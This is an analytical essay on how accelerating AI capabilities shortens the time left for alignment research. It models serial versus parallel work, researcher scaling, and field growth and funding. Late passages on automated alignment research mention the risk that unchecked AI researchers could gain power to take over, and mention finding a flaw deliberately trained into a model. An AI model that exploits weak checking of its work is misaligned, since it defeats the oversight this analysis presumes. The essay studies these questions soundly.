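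The loss of ten percentage points comes from the cases in which AI would have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. In those cases the field would have finished just in time, and now it doesn't. If AI would have arrived sooner than that, the field was going to fail anyway, and if later, it still succeeds. More generally, if k is the length of the acceleration,

loss in the chance of success = probability that the original deadline falls within k after the serial work ends

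Losing research time lowers the chance of finishing before the deadline by less when the range of possible deadlines is wider. If the research needs 25 more years and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 5 to 45 years from now, losing two years would lower that chance from 50% to 45%. If the range were only 23 to 27 years, the same loss would lower it from 50% to zero.

Uncertainty therefore removes the sudden drop from success to failure, but it also means that losing the first year is no longer harmless. With a range of 15 to 35 years, each lost month lowers the chance of success by about 0.4 percentage points. A developer can't excuse a short acceleration because it probably won't be decisive, since the 0.4 points measure the small chance that it will be.

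### Partial success

Soares's four chunks are useless until they are complete. Several of his readers thought alignment was more likely a matter of degree. One suggested that a practical craft without a rigorous theory might be good enough for AI systems about as capable as people. Researchers could then use those systems to improve the craft before anyone built the next ones. As long as the craft stayed ahead of capabilities, nobody would need to finish 25 years of theory before the first dangerous system appeared.

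People who take the serial view don't usually ask for perfection. Yudkowsky has written that he would accept a powerful AI system that completed some vital task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods can't achieve even this. The disagreement is therefore more about how much an incomplete theory would help than about how safe AI ought to be.

If partial progress does help, losing serial time still does harm, and not necessarily much less. Suppose each year of serial work reduces the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. Speeding up AI by two years then raises the risk by four points, whether AI was due in 20 years or 30. That is less than the ten points in the uncertain-deadline example, but if the deadline in that example could fall anywhere from 5 to 45 years away, the two models give nearly the same answer.

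Some serial steps may also have to wait for better AI rather than for researchers' thinking. A reader of Soares gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems. Researchers could make little sense of the parts of very small image-recognition networks, but could mostly understand the corresponding parts of larger ones. Learning to interpret each new type of system also took several successive steps. If acceleration brought larger networks sooner, researchers would lose serial time only on the steps that depended on their own thinking.

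### Steps that are unnecessary or too long

The serial argument fails if people can align AI without a new theory. One participant in *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research?*, a short 2020 discussion, pointed to an interview in which Christiano appeared to reject the idea that safety research is harder to divide among researchers than other AI research. If he is right, lost time still reduces the amount of safety research, but adding researchers can make up for the loss.

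Few people can be sure whether the theory is necessary, so the expected loss depends on how likely they think it is. In the uncertain-deadline example, for someone who gives it a 50% chance, the expected loss from two fewer years is five percentage points instead of ten. For someone who gives it a 10% chance, the expected loss is one point, plus whatever the loss of parallel research adds. Even a fairly sceptical developer can't ignore a loss of that size if a catastrophe is at stake.

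Parallel research can also help decide which theory is worth pursuing. One of Soares's readers noted that putting serial work first makes most sense if somebody already knows how to assign researchers to the right problems. If nobody does, 20 quick experiments might show that a promising theory rests on a mistake and save someone years of work. Some of the 900 researcher-years might then shorten the 25-year chunks, which Soares's model doesn't allow for.

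The serial steps may instead be necessary but take much too long to finish, with or without an acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that Christiano expects much faster progress in 2027 and 2028, which could soon lead to AI agents better than the best people at almost everything. Anyone who accepts both that forecast and Soares's 25 years should expect alignment to fail on the present course, and a small acceleration to make little difference. A more pessimistic version of the serial argument therefore gives less reason to oppose any particular acceleration.

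Soares acknowledged that decades of further research would require AI to take longer than his median forecast, but said that when he imagined things going well, he expected people to have had more time. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI becomes dangerous within 15 years, in which case the theorists fail, and a 10% chance that it does so between 15 and 35 years from now, with every year equally likely. The overall chance of success is then 5%. Accelerating AI by two years reduces it to 4%, a loss of only one percentage point but a fifth of the chance of success.

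## How much adding researchers speeds up a field

Most research lies somewhere between work that divides perfectly and work that doesn't divide at all. Economists who study innovation describe where it lies with a number called λ (the Greek letter lambda). In their formula, a field with N researchers makes progress at a rate proportional to

N^λ

Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress at λ = 1 and has no effect at λ = 0. Between those values, each new researcher helps, but less than the one before. Doubling the size of a field speeds it up by 41% at λ = 0.5 and by 15% at λ = 0.2. Economists call these diminishing returns the "stepping-on-toes" effect because they attribute them largely to researchers duplicating one another's work.

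Suppose the deadline for alignment is 24 months away and an acceleration removes one of them. The field must now do 24 months' work in 23, so its rate has to rise by a factor of 24/23. If N is the old number of researchers and N′ the number it now needs,

N′/N = (24/23)^(1/λ)

The field needs about 4% more researchers at λ = 1, 9% more at λ = 0.5 and 24% more at λ = 0.2. Longer losses get expensive quickly when λ is low:

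| Months lost out of 24 | Extra researchers at λ = 1 | Extra researchers at λ = 0.5 | Extra researchers at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 9% | 24% |
| 3 | 14% | 31% | 95% |
| 6 | 33% | 78% | 321% |
| 12 | 100% | 300% | 3,100% |

These figures assume that the recruits start work today. If the field reacts only after a year, when it has 11 months left instead of 12, it needs 9%, 19% or 55% more people to make up for the one lost month. The table also gives every month equal weight, so it understates the loss for a field whose growth depends on calendar time.

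Past discoveries can make new ones easier, or harder if the easy ones have already been made. Economists allow for this by multiplying N^λ by A^φ, where A is the stock of knowledge and φ (phi) is positive if knowledge helps and negative if it hinders. φ doesn't change the table, because the field has to pass through the same stages of knowledge whether it takes 23 months or 24, and φ makes each stage easier or harder by the same amount in both cases. As long as the number of researchers stays constant over the period, the number needed depends only on λ.

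### Estimates from economies and scientific fields

Economists usually estimate λ by comparing the resources that countries or industries put into research with the new knowledge produced, often measured by patents or productivity. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined results from many such studies and found an average λ of about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that the published studies may not be typical of all the results researchers obtained.

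The estimates vary considerably around the average. They tended to be higher when studies measured research by the labour that went into it, accounted for links between countries, or used instrumental variables, a technique for separating cause from correlation. Because this section is about adding researchers, 0.2 may be too low. But estimates were lower in studies of only rich countries, where most alignment research takes place.

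A more serious problem is that a whole economy is a poor model of a small field. A country that doubles its research effort has to fund weaker projects, and many of its new researchers will work on problems that thousands of others are already working on. A young field may still have important problems that nobody is working on, so its λ could be much higher, at least until people take up those problems. Its λ could also be lower if everyone in the field is waiting for the same idea.

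A field can also grow too large for its members to notice good ideas. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, proposed two reasons. Readers with too many papers to follow judge a new one by its relation to the famous ones. Also, when many new ideas arrive together, none holds people's attention long enough to spread. They tested the theory on citations among about 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published from 1960 to 2014.

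The list of most-cited papers changed much less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is positive when later authors cite a paper by itself more often than together with the work it built on. The last column below multiplies their percentages by the size of the field.

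| Papers a year in the field | Share with positive disruption | Share among the 5% most disruptive of all papers | Number among that 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

The shares fall steeply, but the number of highly disruptive papers still rises. If we count each of those as one unit of progress and use the number of papers as a proxy for the number of researchers, growth from 1,000 to 10,000 papers gives a λ of about 0.6, and growth from 10,000 to 100,000 gives about 0.2. This conversion is crude, but it suggests that λ isn't fixed for a field and may fall as the field gets crowded. If so, alignment should gain more from new researchers now than it will once it is large.

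Chu and Evans acknowledged that they couldn't rule out other explanations, such as fields maturing as they grow, although field size had an effect beyond that of time. Citations also measure attention rather than progress. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, but Chu and Evans noted that hardly anyone would call that field stagnant. The difference matters a lot for alignment, because a developer can adopt a good safety method that few people have cited. But somebody at the company has to notice it first, and alignment papers compete with other machine learning papers for readers.

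### Late software projects

Researchers on the same project have to avoid duplicating work and keep one another informed. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding manpower to a late software project makes it later. The number of pairs of people who might need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size, from 10 pairs in a team of five to 190 in a team of 20. Newcomers also have to learn the project, usually from people who would otherwise be working on it.

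Suppose a team of ten engineers takes on five more. Each newcomer trains for two months, contributing nothing during that time and taking up half the time of one experienced engineer. The team therefore does 7.5 engineer-months of work in each of the first two months and 15 a month after that. If the deadline is four months away, the team completes 45 engineer-months of work instead of the 40 it would have completed without the newcomers. If the deadline is three months away, they make no difference to the total, and if it is two months away, they reduce it by a quarter.

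Brooks's law in this form is about timing, which λ doesn't capture. It makes recruiting a less effective response to an acceleration in AI capabilities, because the acceleration increases the need for researchers but leaves new recruits less time to make up for the time spent training them.

Researchers have used open-source software projects to test whether larger teams produce less per person even when a project isn't late. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev et al., 2022) covers 201 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people and more than 100,000 developers in total. It measures output per person over 42-week periods in eight ways, such as lines of code changed. Doubling a team's size was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in output per person. Total output was therefore 1.40 to 1.56 times as large, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.49 to 0.64.

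The comparison holds constant how many colleagues' code each developer edits and what share of the editing is of other people's code. Both change as real teams grow, so the overall effect of growth could be different. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) summarises an earlier study of 58 large projects, which linked the decline in output per person to the increasingly dense network of people editing one another's work. This pattern is expected if coordination is the cause.

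Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that the output of open-source projects rises more than proportionally as they grow, which would mean a λ above 1. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors that found the same, though the advantage began to fade above ten people. Gote and colleagues attribute such conflicts to differences in how researchers choose projects, measure output and allow for other influences. Their own sample deliberately covers the full range of team sizes, which makes their result more convincing for large teams than for small ones.

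Even a reliable λ for software would be an uncertain guide to alignment. A large open-source project attracts many people who contribute once and leave, which lowers average output per contributor even if contributors don't slow each other down. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research progress, since a researcher may spend a month showing that an idea doesn't work. And alignment researchers are spread across many teams, while Brooks's law applies more closely to a laboratory that triples its safety staff than to a field in which three times as many laboratories work separately.

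### Evidence from AI research

Few estimates exist for AI research itself. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) studies the chess program Stockfish, whose efficiency grew by 55% a year while the resources spent on improving it grew by 23%. Dividing the two rates suggests that each 1% of extra resources brought 2.4% more efficiency. A fuller statistical model puts the figure at about 0.8%, but that figure combines λ with the effect of past discoveries on later ones. On data not used to fit it, the model predicted only slightly better than a version with λ fixed at zero, in which extra resources have no effect.

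Experiments with AI agents can vary the number of researchers directly, which is hard to do with people. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a group of ten agents looked for better ways to train a small model, with each training run limited to ten minutes. The group completed 18.15 trials an hour, compared with 2.26 for a single agent. If progress were proportional to the number of trials, λ would be about 0.9. But if the trials are variations on one idea, a group can run eight times as many and learn much less than eight times as much.

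In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than one laboratory working alone, but they cost $280 in total instead of $92, and some of their work was redundant.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of λ for alignment research. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 is reasonable for rough calculations, since it covers the average from economies and most of the range from GitHub. With λ in that range, making up for one lost month out of 24 would take 7% to 24% more researchers. The true λ could easily fall outside the range, because the evidence comes from activities that only loosely resemble alignment research.

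### A ceiling on parallel research

The formula N^λ is unreliable for large accelerations because it implies that, if λ is above zero, enough researchers can do any amount of work in any amount of time. Under the formula, a field could do 24 months' work in one month with 576 times as many people if λ = 0.5, or about eight million times as many if λ = 0.2, but in practice this might be impossible with any number of people.

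Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report for the research group Epoch AI, makes this objection to the standard models. He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably several times over. He proposes that effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing their work and putting it back together:

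effective research = the smaller of R and P

Here R is the amount of research effort available and P is the most that the field can use at once. Suppose a field can use 1,000 researchers, and λ is 0.5 up to that point. If it has 800 researchers and loses one month of 24, it can make up the loss by growing to 871. If it has 950, it would need 1,034, so no amount of money can make up the whole loss. Soares's model, with its 25-year chunks, is an extreme case in which the field can use only four people at once.

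Better tools can raise the ceiling. An accurate enough simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more AI agents productively. He thinks the ceiling usually rose fast enough in the past that the shortage of researchers mattered more than the ceiling did. If this is true of alignment today, the field mainly needs people, and λ is a fair guide to what they would add. People who believe alignment needs a long series of insights would disagree.

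Trammell is mainly concerned with what happens once AI systems do AI research and the number of "researchers" grows explosively. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself improves, the explosion takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but argues that we can't tell from the usual evidence when it will come.

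Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has a ceiling. The first is that experiments take serial time. Much of the computation in a training run has to wait for earlier computation, so extra chips allow more runs but don't make each one shorter. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. AI agents should be better at some of this than people, since they can share code, records and even their starting state, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching to them. But copies of the same model currently share the same biases. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

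Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are less worried about bottlenecks. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or runaway growth, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This is a good answer to the concern that the remaining human tasks will slow down the rest, but it doesn't address Trammell's ceiling, which would remain after machines had taken over every task.

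### Whether capabilities research has the same limits

If capabilities research is just as hard to divide as alignment research, it may seem that adding people to both can't put alignment at a disadvantage. That is true when the acceleration comes from hiring. Write λ_c for capabilities and λ_a for alignment, and suppose that developers take on 10% more capabilities researchers. To complete as much work before the new deadline as it would have before the old one, the alignment field has to grow by a factor of

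1.1^(λ_c/λ_a)

| | λ_a = 0.5 | λ_a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ_c = 0.5 | 10% more alignment researchers | 27% more |
| λ_c = 0.2 | 4% more | 10% more |

When λ_a and λ_c are equal, alignment can keep up with capabilities by growing at the same percentage rate, which takes fewer new people because alignment is the smaller field. Economic growth adds researchers to both fields, so Yudkowsky's argument about it requires λ_c to be higher than λ_a.

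If the acceleration comes instead from a discovery or a larger training run, the deadline moves closer without any growth in the number of capabilities researchers, so the loss depends only on λ_a. If λ_a is 0.2, alignment research needs 24% more people to make up for losing one month out of 24, even if capabilities research is equally hard to divide. The argument from lost time therefore doesn't always require λ to differ between the two fields.

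Even so, computing power is the best reason to expect a difference between capabilities and safety research. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI automates the economy, links the share of tasks that AI can perform to the computation used in training. Developers can spread most of that computation over more chips, although the steps of training must happen in order. A company with enough money can therefore improve its systems without waiting for anyone to have a new idea. Safety researchers also use chips, but they have no comparably reliable rule for turning computation into safer systems.

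There are also reasons to think capabilities research might be harder than alignment research to speed up by adding people. It is the larger field, so it should be more crowded if the pattern in scientific papers carries over. Companies hide their methods from competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence, so rivals have to spend effort rediscovering them. And Trammell developed his ceiling with AI research in mind. If capabilities research reaches such a ceiling first, the deadline comes later than forecasters expect, and alignment researchers gain calendar time, which helps them most if their work is serial.

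Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to improve the training of a small language model, and observing when extra agents start to duplicate work. Running the same experiment on an alignment problem, such as finding a flaw deliberately trained into a model, would give estimates of λ_c and λ_a that could be compared. The experiment would work only for problems whose answers a program can score, which excludes the theoretical work that Yudkowsky and Soares consider most serious.

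## Growth of the alignment field over time

The earlier examples used an invented field that completes 50 researcher-years of alignment work a month. The real field was about that size in 2025. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, an online discussion of the field's size, estimates that 600 people worked full-time in technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Another 500 worked on policy, governance and other non-technical subjects. The same writer counted about 300 technical researchers in 2022, and a reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30. The field therefore completed perhaps 2.5 researcher-years of work a month in 2015, 25 in 2022 and 50 in 2025.

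### Counting researchers

The 2025 estimate adds up the staff of about 70 organisations. The number of people working full time on safety at each one is a guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The best-fitting curve rises by 21% a year, compared with 28% in the same author's 2022 model. Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years is growth of about 26% a year, so 25% is a reasonable round figure.

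The field may have grown faster than the 2025 curve shows, because the curve uses each organisation's present size for every year since it began. For example, it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010, which inflates the early numbers. An increase from 30 researchers in 2015 to 600 in 2025 would require growth of 35% a year.

The count also leaves out some researchers. It lists ten technical researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a member of the group thought there were about 18. It omits academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and many Chinese groups. Another reader noticed that the new count had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 researchers.

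Staff inside AI companies are the hardest to count. The 2025 estimate includes 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. A Bloomberg column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 at these three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and people who find bugs for a reward. It found 119 people at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the 2025 estimate. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low but wouldn't supply their own. If other companies' safety work has grown as fast as OpenAI's did during 2026, 25% a year greatly understates growth in this part of the field.

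The number of published papers has grown faster than the number of researchers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers accepted in 2020 at the conferences it covers and 1,282 in 2025, so the number roughly doubled every year. The conferences also grew, but safety's share of their papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. These figures are hard to convert into researcher-years because a paper may take two people a month or ten people a year.

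### Funding

In 2024, the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. In 2025, it committed $351 million. In September 2026, it reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year and had committed $352 million in August alone.

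Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, including Coefficient, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because one fund passes it to another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates, but the increase is still very large. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

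Tripling funding won't triple the research done in the same year, partly because grants often cover several years. Coefficient's renewal for Epoch AI, for instance, is $68 million over three years. Coefficient also encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, which may help them a great deal but doesn't increase the number of researchers in proportion to the money spent.

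Somebody also has to decide where the money should go. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, warns that if the teams hire one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars will usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient was recruiting, so it had reason to stress the shortage, and one commenter doubted it, naming five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The reply was partly that some of these groups might be waiting because nobody had time to examine their requests, which would support the post's claim.

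### How the work piles up near the deadline

If the amount of work grows by 25% a year, so does the total that researchers have ever done. Suppose that total is 100 units when the final year begins. It will be 125 when the year ends, so the final year contributes 25 units, or 20% of everything. For growth at an annual rate g,

share of all work done in the final month = 1 − (1 + g)^(−1/12)

To find the share for a month n years earlier, divide by (1 + g)^n. The table gives results for three growth rates.

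| Annual growth | Final year | Final month | A month five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 100% | 50% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

These shares don't depend on when the deadline falls, provided that growth has been steady for a long time and continues until then. They are shares of effort, and progress is less concentrated at the end if λ is below 1. At 25% growth and a λ of 0.5, the final month accounts for 1.8% of the effort but 0.9% of the progress.

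Conference papers are even more concentrated in recent years than the 25% row implies. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, accepted 2,328 safety papers between 2019 and the summer of 2026. Three-quarters of these appeared in 2025 and 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place.

### Ord's account of when work is worth most

A month's share of the work equals its share of the value only if an hour of work is worth the same at any time. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives reasons to think an hour's value depends on when someone does the work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Ord had a period of decades in mind, because experts surveyed at the time gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI.

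One of Ord's considerations, which he calls nearsightedness, favours late work because people see distant problems less clearly than near ones. A researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers know more and have better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

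The subjects of conference papers give his argument some support. From 2020 to 2022, the largest area of safety research was adversarial robustness, or making models resist inputs designed to fool them. In 2023, interpretability overtook it, and testing for dangerous capabilities, which had hardly existed before, became a separate subject. Early researchers could hardly have specialised in such testing because there were so few dangerous capabilities to test.

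Ord gave four reasons to do other kinds of work early:

- **Course setting** means finding out which direction to take. If people are training for the wrong problem, it is better to discover this before they have spent ten years on it.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining lasting abilities, such as a degree or a more efficient organisation. The sooner someone has these, the longer they can use them.
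- **Growth** means using work now to obtain more work later. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- **Serial depth** means that research needing serial time has to start early enough to finish.

He thought early work on growth or course setting could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If he measured value the same way in both guesses, a year spent recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred years of specific research done then. But he offered no model or data for either figure, and he warned that growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

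Serial depth was the factor Ord felt least certain about. He agreed that nobody should save all the research for the final year, but couldn't tell how far ahead it needed to start. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, far shorter than Soares's 25-year chunks. Ord also had to weigh an early start against the risk of working on the wrong thing. If he was right about nearsightedness, someone who starts a 25-year chunk of theory early enough to finish it is also likely to choose the wrong chunk.

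### What an early month leaves behind

In Ord's account, early months of alignment research look unproductive if we count only their results, but valuable if we also count the people trained during them.

Suppose ten researchers each spend a tenth of their time for a year recruiting and training others, for a total of one researcher-year. The field grows by 25% a year, so 2.5 people join. If recruitment caused all of this growth, those 2.5 people and everyone they later bring in will complete 83 researcher-years over the next ten years. But if recruitment caused only a quarter of the growth, and the rest would have happened anyway, the gain is 8.3 researcher-years.

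| Years left when the recruits start | Recruitment causes all growth | Recruitment causes half | Recruitment causes a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 22 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 21 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The figures are researcher-years gained from one researcher-year of recruiting. Spending that year on research would have yielded one. So Ord's hundredfold return is about right for a long period in which people join only if recruited, and his more cautious tenfold figure fits a case where most of them would have joined anyway. With a year left, recruiting may add less research time than it takes.

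Early research can also bring people in, even if its results prove useless. Ord acknowledged that a movement would find it very hard to keep going if its work stayed too abstract, and that early research might give the subject the academic credibility to attract many more researchers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum repost added that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do it too, while only talking about research attracts people who like to talk.

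This kind of growth depends on calendar time, so an acceleration cuts it short. But the size of the loss depends on how much of the field's growth comes from its own earlier efforts. Another reader of Ord's essay wrote that early work would have an especially large effect if the amount of safety work depended on how much people had already done, rather than on time or general progress in AI. The reader thought this might be true of cultured meat, but not of AI safety.

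### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If advances in AI caused most of the field's growth, we would expect growth to speed up soon afterwards.

Conference papers did speed up. A language model sorted every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by its title and abstract, with these results:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
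| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Papers for the 2023 conferences were due between September 2022 and May 2023, so 2024 was the first year in which every paper could be a response to ChatGPT. The number of safety papers grew by 36% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by about 150% a year from 2022 to 2025. Most of the new authors had no evident connection to the older field. In 2019, five of the nine papers had an author or funder from a list of known safety organisations and programmes, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The list misses some connections, but far too few to explain the fall in the share.

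Staff numbers at safety organisations show no such break. A model fitted in 2022, before ChatGPT, gave 484 technical researchers for 2025. Applying the model's 28% growth rate to the 2022 figure of 300 gives about 630. The actual 2025 count was about 600, between these two figures, and some of the increase came from adding organisations that the first count had missed. These organisations may therefore have grown at much the same pace after ChatGPT as before it.

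These two results are compatible if progress in AI drew many outside researchers into safety while the older organisations kept growing at their own pace. How much the newcomers matter depends on whether work such as red-teaming today's chatbots (attacking them to find weaknesses) will help to align much more capable systems. Anyone who thinks it will should attribute most recent growth to progress in capabilities, but someone who values only the older organisations' work has less reason to.

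Throughout the field's history, AI has been improving while safety researchers have been recruiting, so we can't use the years before ChatGPT to determine what growth would have been without AI progress. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that safety publications had been increasing since 2016 and assumed that the spread of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was partly responsible. The number of people at safety organisations began to rise quickly around 2020, two years before ChatGPT but in the same year as GPT-3.

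New organisations are also hard to attribute to one cause. Those that began in 2023 or later employed about 40% of the researchers in the 2025 count. The largest was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50, which the government probably would not have set up so quickly without the alarm over recent progress. But Apollo Research, which had 19, began with people the field had already trained. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, attended the research training programme MATS and has said, in a quotation MATS uses, that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without it.

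MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. By 2026, each cohort had about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*. The programme reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work on alignment, transparency or security. It may not have caused this, since people who apply already want to enter the field.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, or roughly 18 for each place, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). Some of them would have made poor researchers, but the programme evidently had plenty of interest. If progress in AI attracts many more applicants than mentors can teach, the field's growth depends on how many mentors it has already trained. Faster progress that attracts applicants a month earlier won't help much if it also leaves a month less to train mentors beforehand.

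Funding has grown for a similar mixture of reasons. Coefficient's main reasons for spending faster include rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI coding agents and the growth of AI companies' revenue. But four funders that already existed in 2019 (Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund) account for nearly three-quarters of the funding that Manifund forecasts for 2026. Progress in AI persuaded these funders to give more, but they could give on this scale because earlier efforts had created them and given them years of experience. Coefficient also says that organisations need calendar time to expand, hire and make plans, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

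The evidence doesn't give a reliable figure for how much of the field's growth is calendar-driven, but a share close to zero looks unlikely. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the deadline and the growth rate. Suppose the field grows by 25% a year and the deadline is five years away. The formula for mixed growth then puts the loss from a month's acceleration at 0.6% of all the work if growth is entirely capability-driven, 1.2% if it is half of each, and 1.8% if it is entirely calendar-driven. With only two years left, the range narrows to between 1.2% and 1.8%. But if the field is now doubling every year, as the number of papers did from 2020 to 2025, the loss with two years left is between 1.4% and 5.6%, so the cause of growth still matters a great deal.

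## How AI research labour changes the value of early months

The alignment field has grown by recruiting and training people, which takes years. AI research labour, meaning research done by AI systems instead of people, could expand the field much faster, because a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a system at once. It is therefore an extreme form of capability-driven growth. If AI systems will soon do most alignment research, losing a month of human work today may hardly matter. But they can also speed up capabilities research, and somebody has to check their work.

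Ajeya Cotra, who in 2024 led technical AI safety grantmaking at what is now Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in February 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to rely more on AI systems for safety work as the systems improve. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls automating alignment research really important and thinks there is a real chance of doing it safely, but sees many ways to fail. One of his reasons for wanting it is that people alone may not be able to do enough thinking in the time available. His previous essay in the same series uses the term "AI for AI safety" for the wider strategy of directing the labour of the most advanced systems towards safety in particular.

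### Ten times the speed

Suppose people do alignment research at their present pace for 24 months. AI systems then become good enough to do it too, and the field works ten times as fast for the remaining 12 months before the deadline. If one month at human pace counts as one unit of work, the field completes 24 units in the human phase and 120 in the AI phase, or 144 in total.

If an acceleration makes both the AI researchers and the deadline arrive a month earlier, the human phase lasts 23 months instead of 24, and the AI phase still lasts 12. The field loses one unit of work, or 0.7% of the total. Without help from AI, the field would have completed only 36 units in the three years, and losing a month would have reduced that by 2.8%.

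The prospect of AI research labour is the strongest argument for placing a low value on early months of alignment research. If AIs did this research at ten times human speed, the field could make up a lost month's work in about three days. It could also skip some of that work if the first AIs to do the research showed that people had been studying the wrong problem.

Reaching the AI phase sooner doesn't necessarily help the field. In this example, the AI phase lasts 12 months whenever it begins, so starting it a month early has the same effect as stopping all alignment research for a month now. Some alignment researchers call the work that has to wait for the last months "endgame safety". Everyone will have to do that work eventually, but there is plenty of other work to do before then.

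### Tasks that stay at human pace

AI systems may do some parts of a research task very quickly while people still have to do the rest. Someone has to decide which question is worth asking, for instance, and whether the answer is believable. If h is the share of each task that stays at human pace, and AI does the remainder k times as fast, then Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

When h is 30% and k is 10, the field works only 2.7 times as fast. It completes 32 units in the AI phase and 56 in total, so losing the early month reduces the total by 1.8% instead of 0.7%. Even if AI systems did their 70% of the work instantly, the field would work only 3.3 times as fast, and the loss would still be 1.6%.

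Cotra worries most about checking the AI systems' work. If people don't know whether they can trust the systems, they can either check everything, which slows the research, or stop checking and risk giving the systems the power to take over. She thinks researchers have to find a way out of this dilemma before the plan can work, but she is fairly optimistic that they can get useful work out of early systems without fully trusting them.

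She also expects some theoretical problems to need three or four insights that even 100 AI systems would have to find one after another. If AI systems worked out the terms of an agreement between the United States and China, officials from both countries would probably still have to meet and ratify it.

### A shorter AI phase

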